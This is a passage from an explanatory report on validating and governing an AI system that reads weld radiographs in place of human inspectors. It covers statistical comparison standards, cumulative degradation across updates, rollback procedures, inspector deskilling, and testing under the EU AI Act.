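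Repeated comparisons can also let standards slip. Lee and colleagues describe another pattern for updates, in which the argument is that a new version shows no statistically significant degradation compared with the old version or an alternative system. A small enough test will almost never detect significant degradation, so finding none proves little. And if each of four updates is allowed to be three percentage points worse than the version before it, a model that starts at 90% can end at 78%. Comparing every version with the original inspectors' performance avoids this cumulative decline.

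### Whether the AI should have to be better

The argument for a single standard is that a missed crack does the same harm whether a person or a model missed it. If a model found 95% of defects and the plant required 99%, it would keep using inspectors who find 90%. Each year of delay would let through ten extra defects, with expected harm of £2 million on the earlier figures. Waiting can also delay other benefits that ONR and the Environment Agency mention: AI could spare inspectors unnecessary radiation doses and free them to inspect elsewhere. ONR wants dutyholders to weigh risks over the system's whole lifetime, and accepts that a new technology may temporarily increase uncertainty if the risks stay tolerable and ALARP.

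There are also good reasons to require more of AI than of human inspectors. Ten inspectors have different weaknesses, while a single model has the same weaknesses on every film, possibly at every plant that buys it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn of such common-cause failures across several reactors. Existing safeguards developed around human mistakes and may work less well against AI, which ONR notes can fail less predictably than traditional software.

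These reasons justify asking for stronger evidence, particularly about rare and shared failures, more than they justify a stricter limit on harm. If the plant has established that a model does less harm than the inspectors, rejecting it because it is an AI makes the plant less safe. But an average detection rate isn't enough to establish that.

Requiring good evidence delays a clearly better model much less than one that only matches the inspectors. If the AI really finds 95% of defects and the inspectors 90%, the plant needs about 160 defects, or ten months of films, for the same 80% chance of showing that the AI is no more than three points worse. A model that is only as good as the inspectors takes six years. Delaying that model doesn't reduce safety, but the plant keeps paying for double running. With 10,000 readings a year at £50 each, six years cost £3 million, plus the price of the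 trial. A plant may reasonably decide that such a model isn't worth testing for so long, and either keep it as a second reader or stop.

### Going back, and keeping the skill to do it

The plant needs to know how to withdraw the AI's authority before granting it any. Restoring last month's version of the software is easy if somebody kept a copy, but it helps only if the update caused the problem. If the scanner has drifted, the old version will get the same bad images. The plant therefore needs a procedure for returning to full human inspection, with triggers fixed in advance, such as a poor result on the monthly test films.

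Going back also means re-examining past work. If the plant discovers a fault after six months, the AI will already have cleared about 4,800 films. The inspectors now read only about 950 films a year, made up of the 470 flagged films and a 5% sample of the rest, so re-reading the backlog at that rate would take about five years. The plant needs enough inspectors of its own or a contract with outside ones, and it has to keep every film along with the version of the model that cleared it.

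The remaining inspectors may also be out of practice. Under the AI-first scheme, 36% of the films they see contain defects, up from 2%. They rarely have to find a faint flaw in a long run of clean film, and trainees might never learn to. Adelard expects operators to be able, in a sense, to do the AI's task themselves, because otherwise they can't judge its output. ONR wants safety cases to address the long-term loss of skills, particularly where people still make the final decision or where safety would suffer if the AI became unavailable.

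A plant can slow this loss by having inspectors read, say, 1,000 unscreened films a year, some with known defects, without seeing the AI's output. At £50 each, this costs £50,000, about a tenth of what the AI-first scheme saves. These readings also maintain the human benchmark the plant needs to judge later versions of the model.

### Testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market or into service, except "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone acts on the output, so a parallel run on live films seems to fall under it even though the run has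 no effect on the plant.

The strictest conditions apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. A model that checks pipework in a working power station might count as high-risk, while one that reads films in a pipe factory might not. For high-risk uses of this kind, Article 60 requires a testing plan approved by a national authority and informed consent from participants, who may include the inspectors. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs, which is easy in a parallel run.

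The time limit is harder to meet. Article 60 allows six months of testing and one six-month extension, but the weld plant would need 18 months to show a 99% detection rate. A longer test would need a different legal route, such as a regulatory sandbox.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules, including Article 60, and 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a plant should check the current text before relying on the original dates. The Act generally doesn't cover a run at a British plant unless someone uses the AI's output in the EU.
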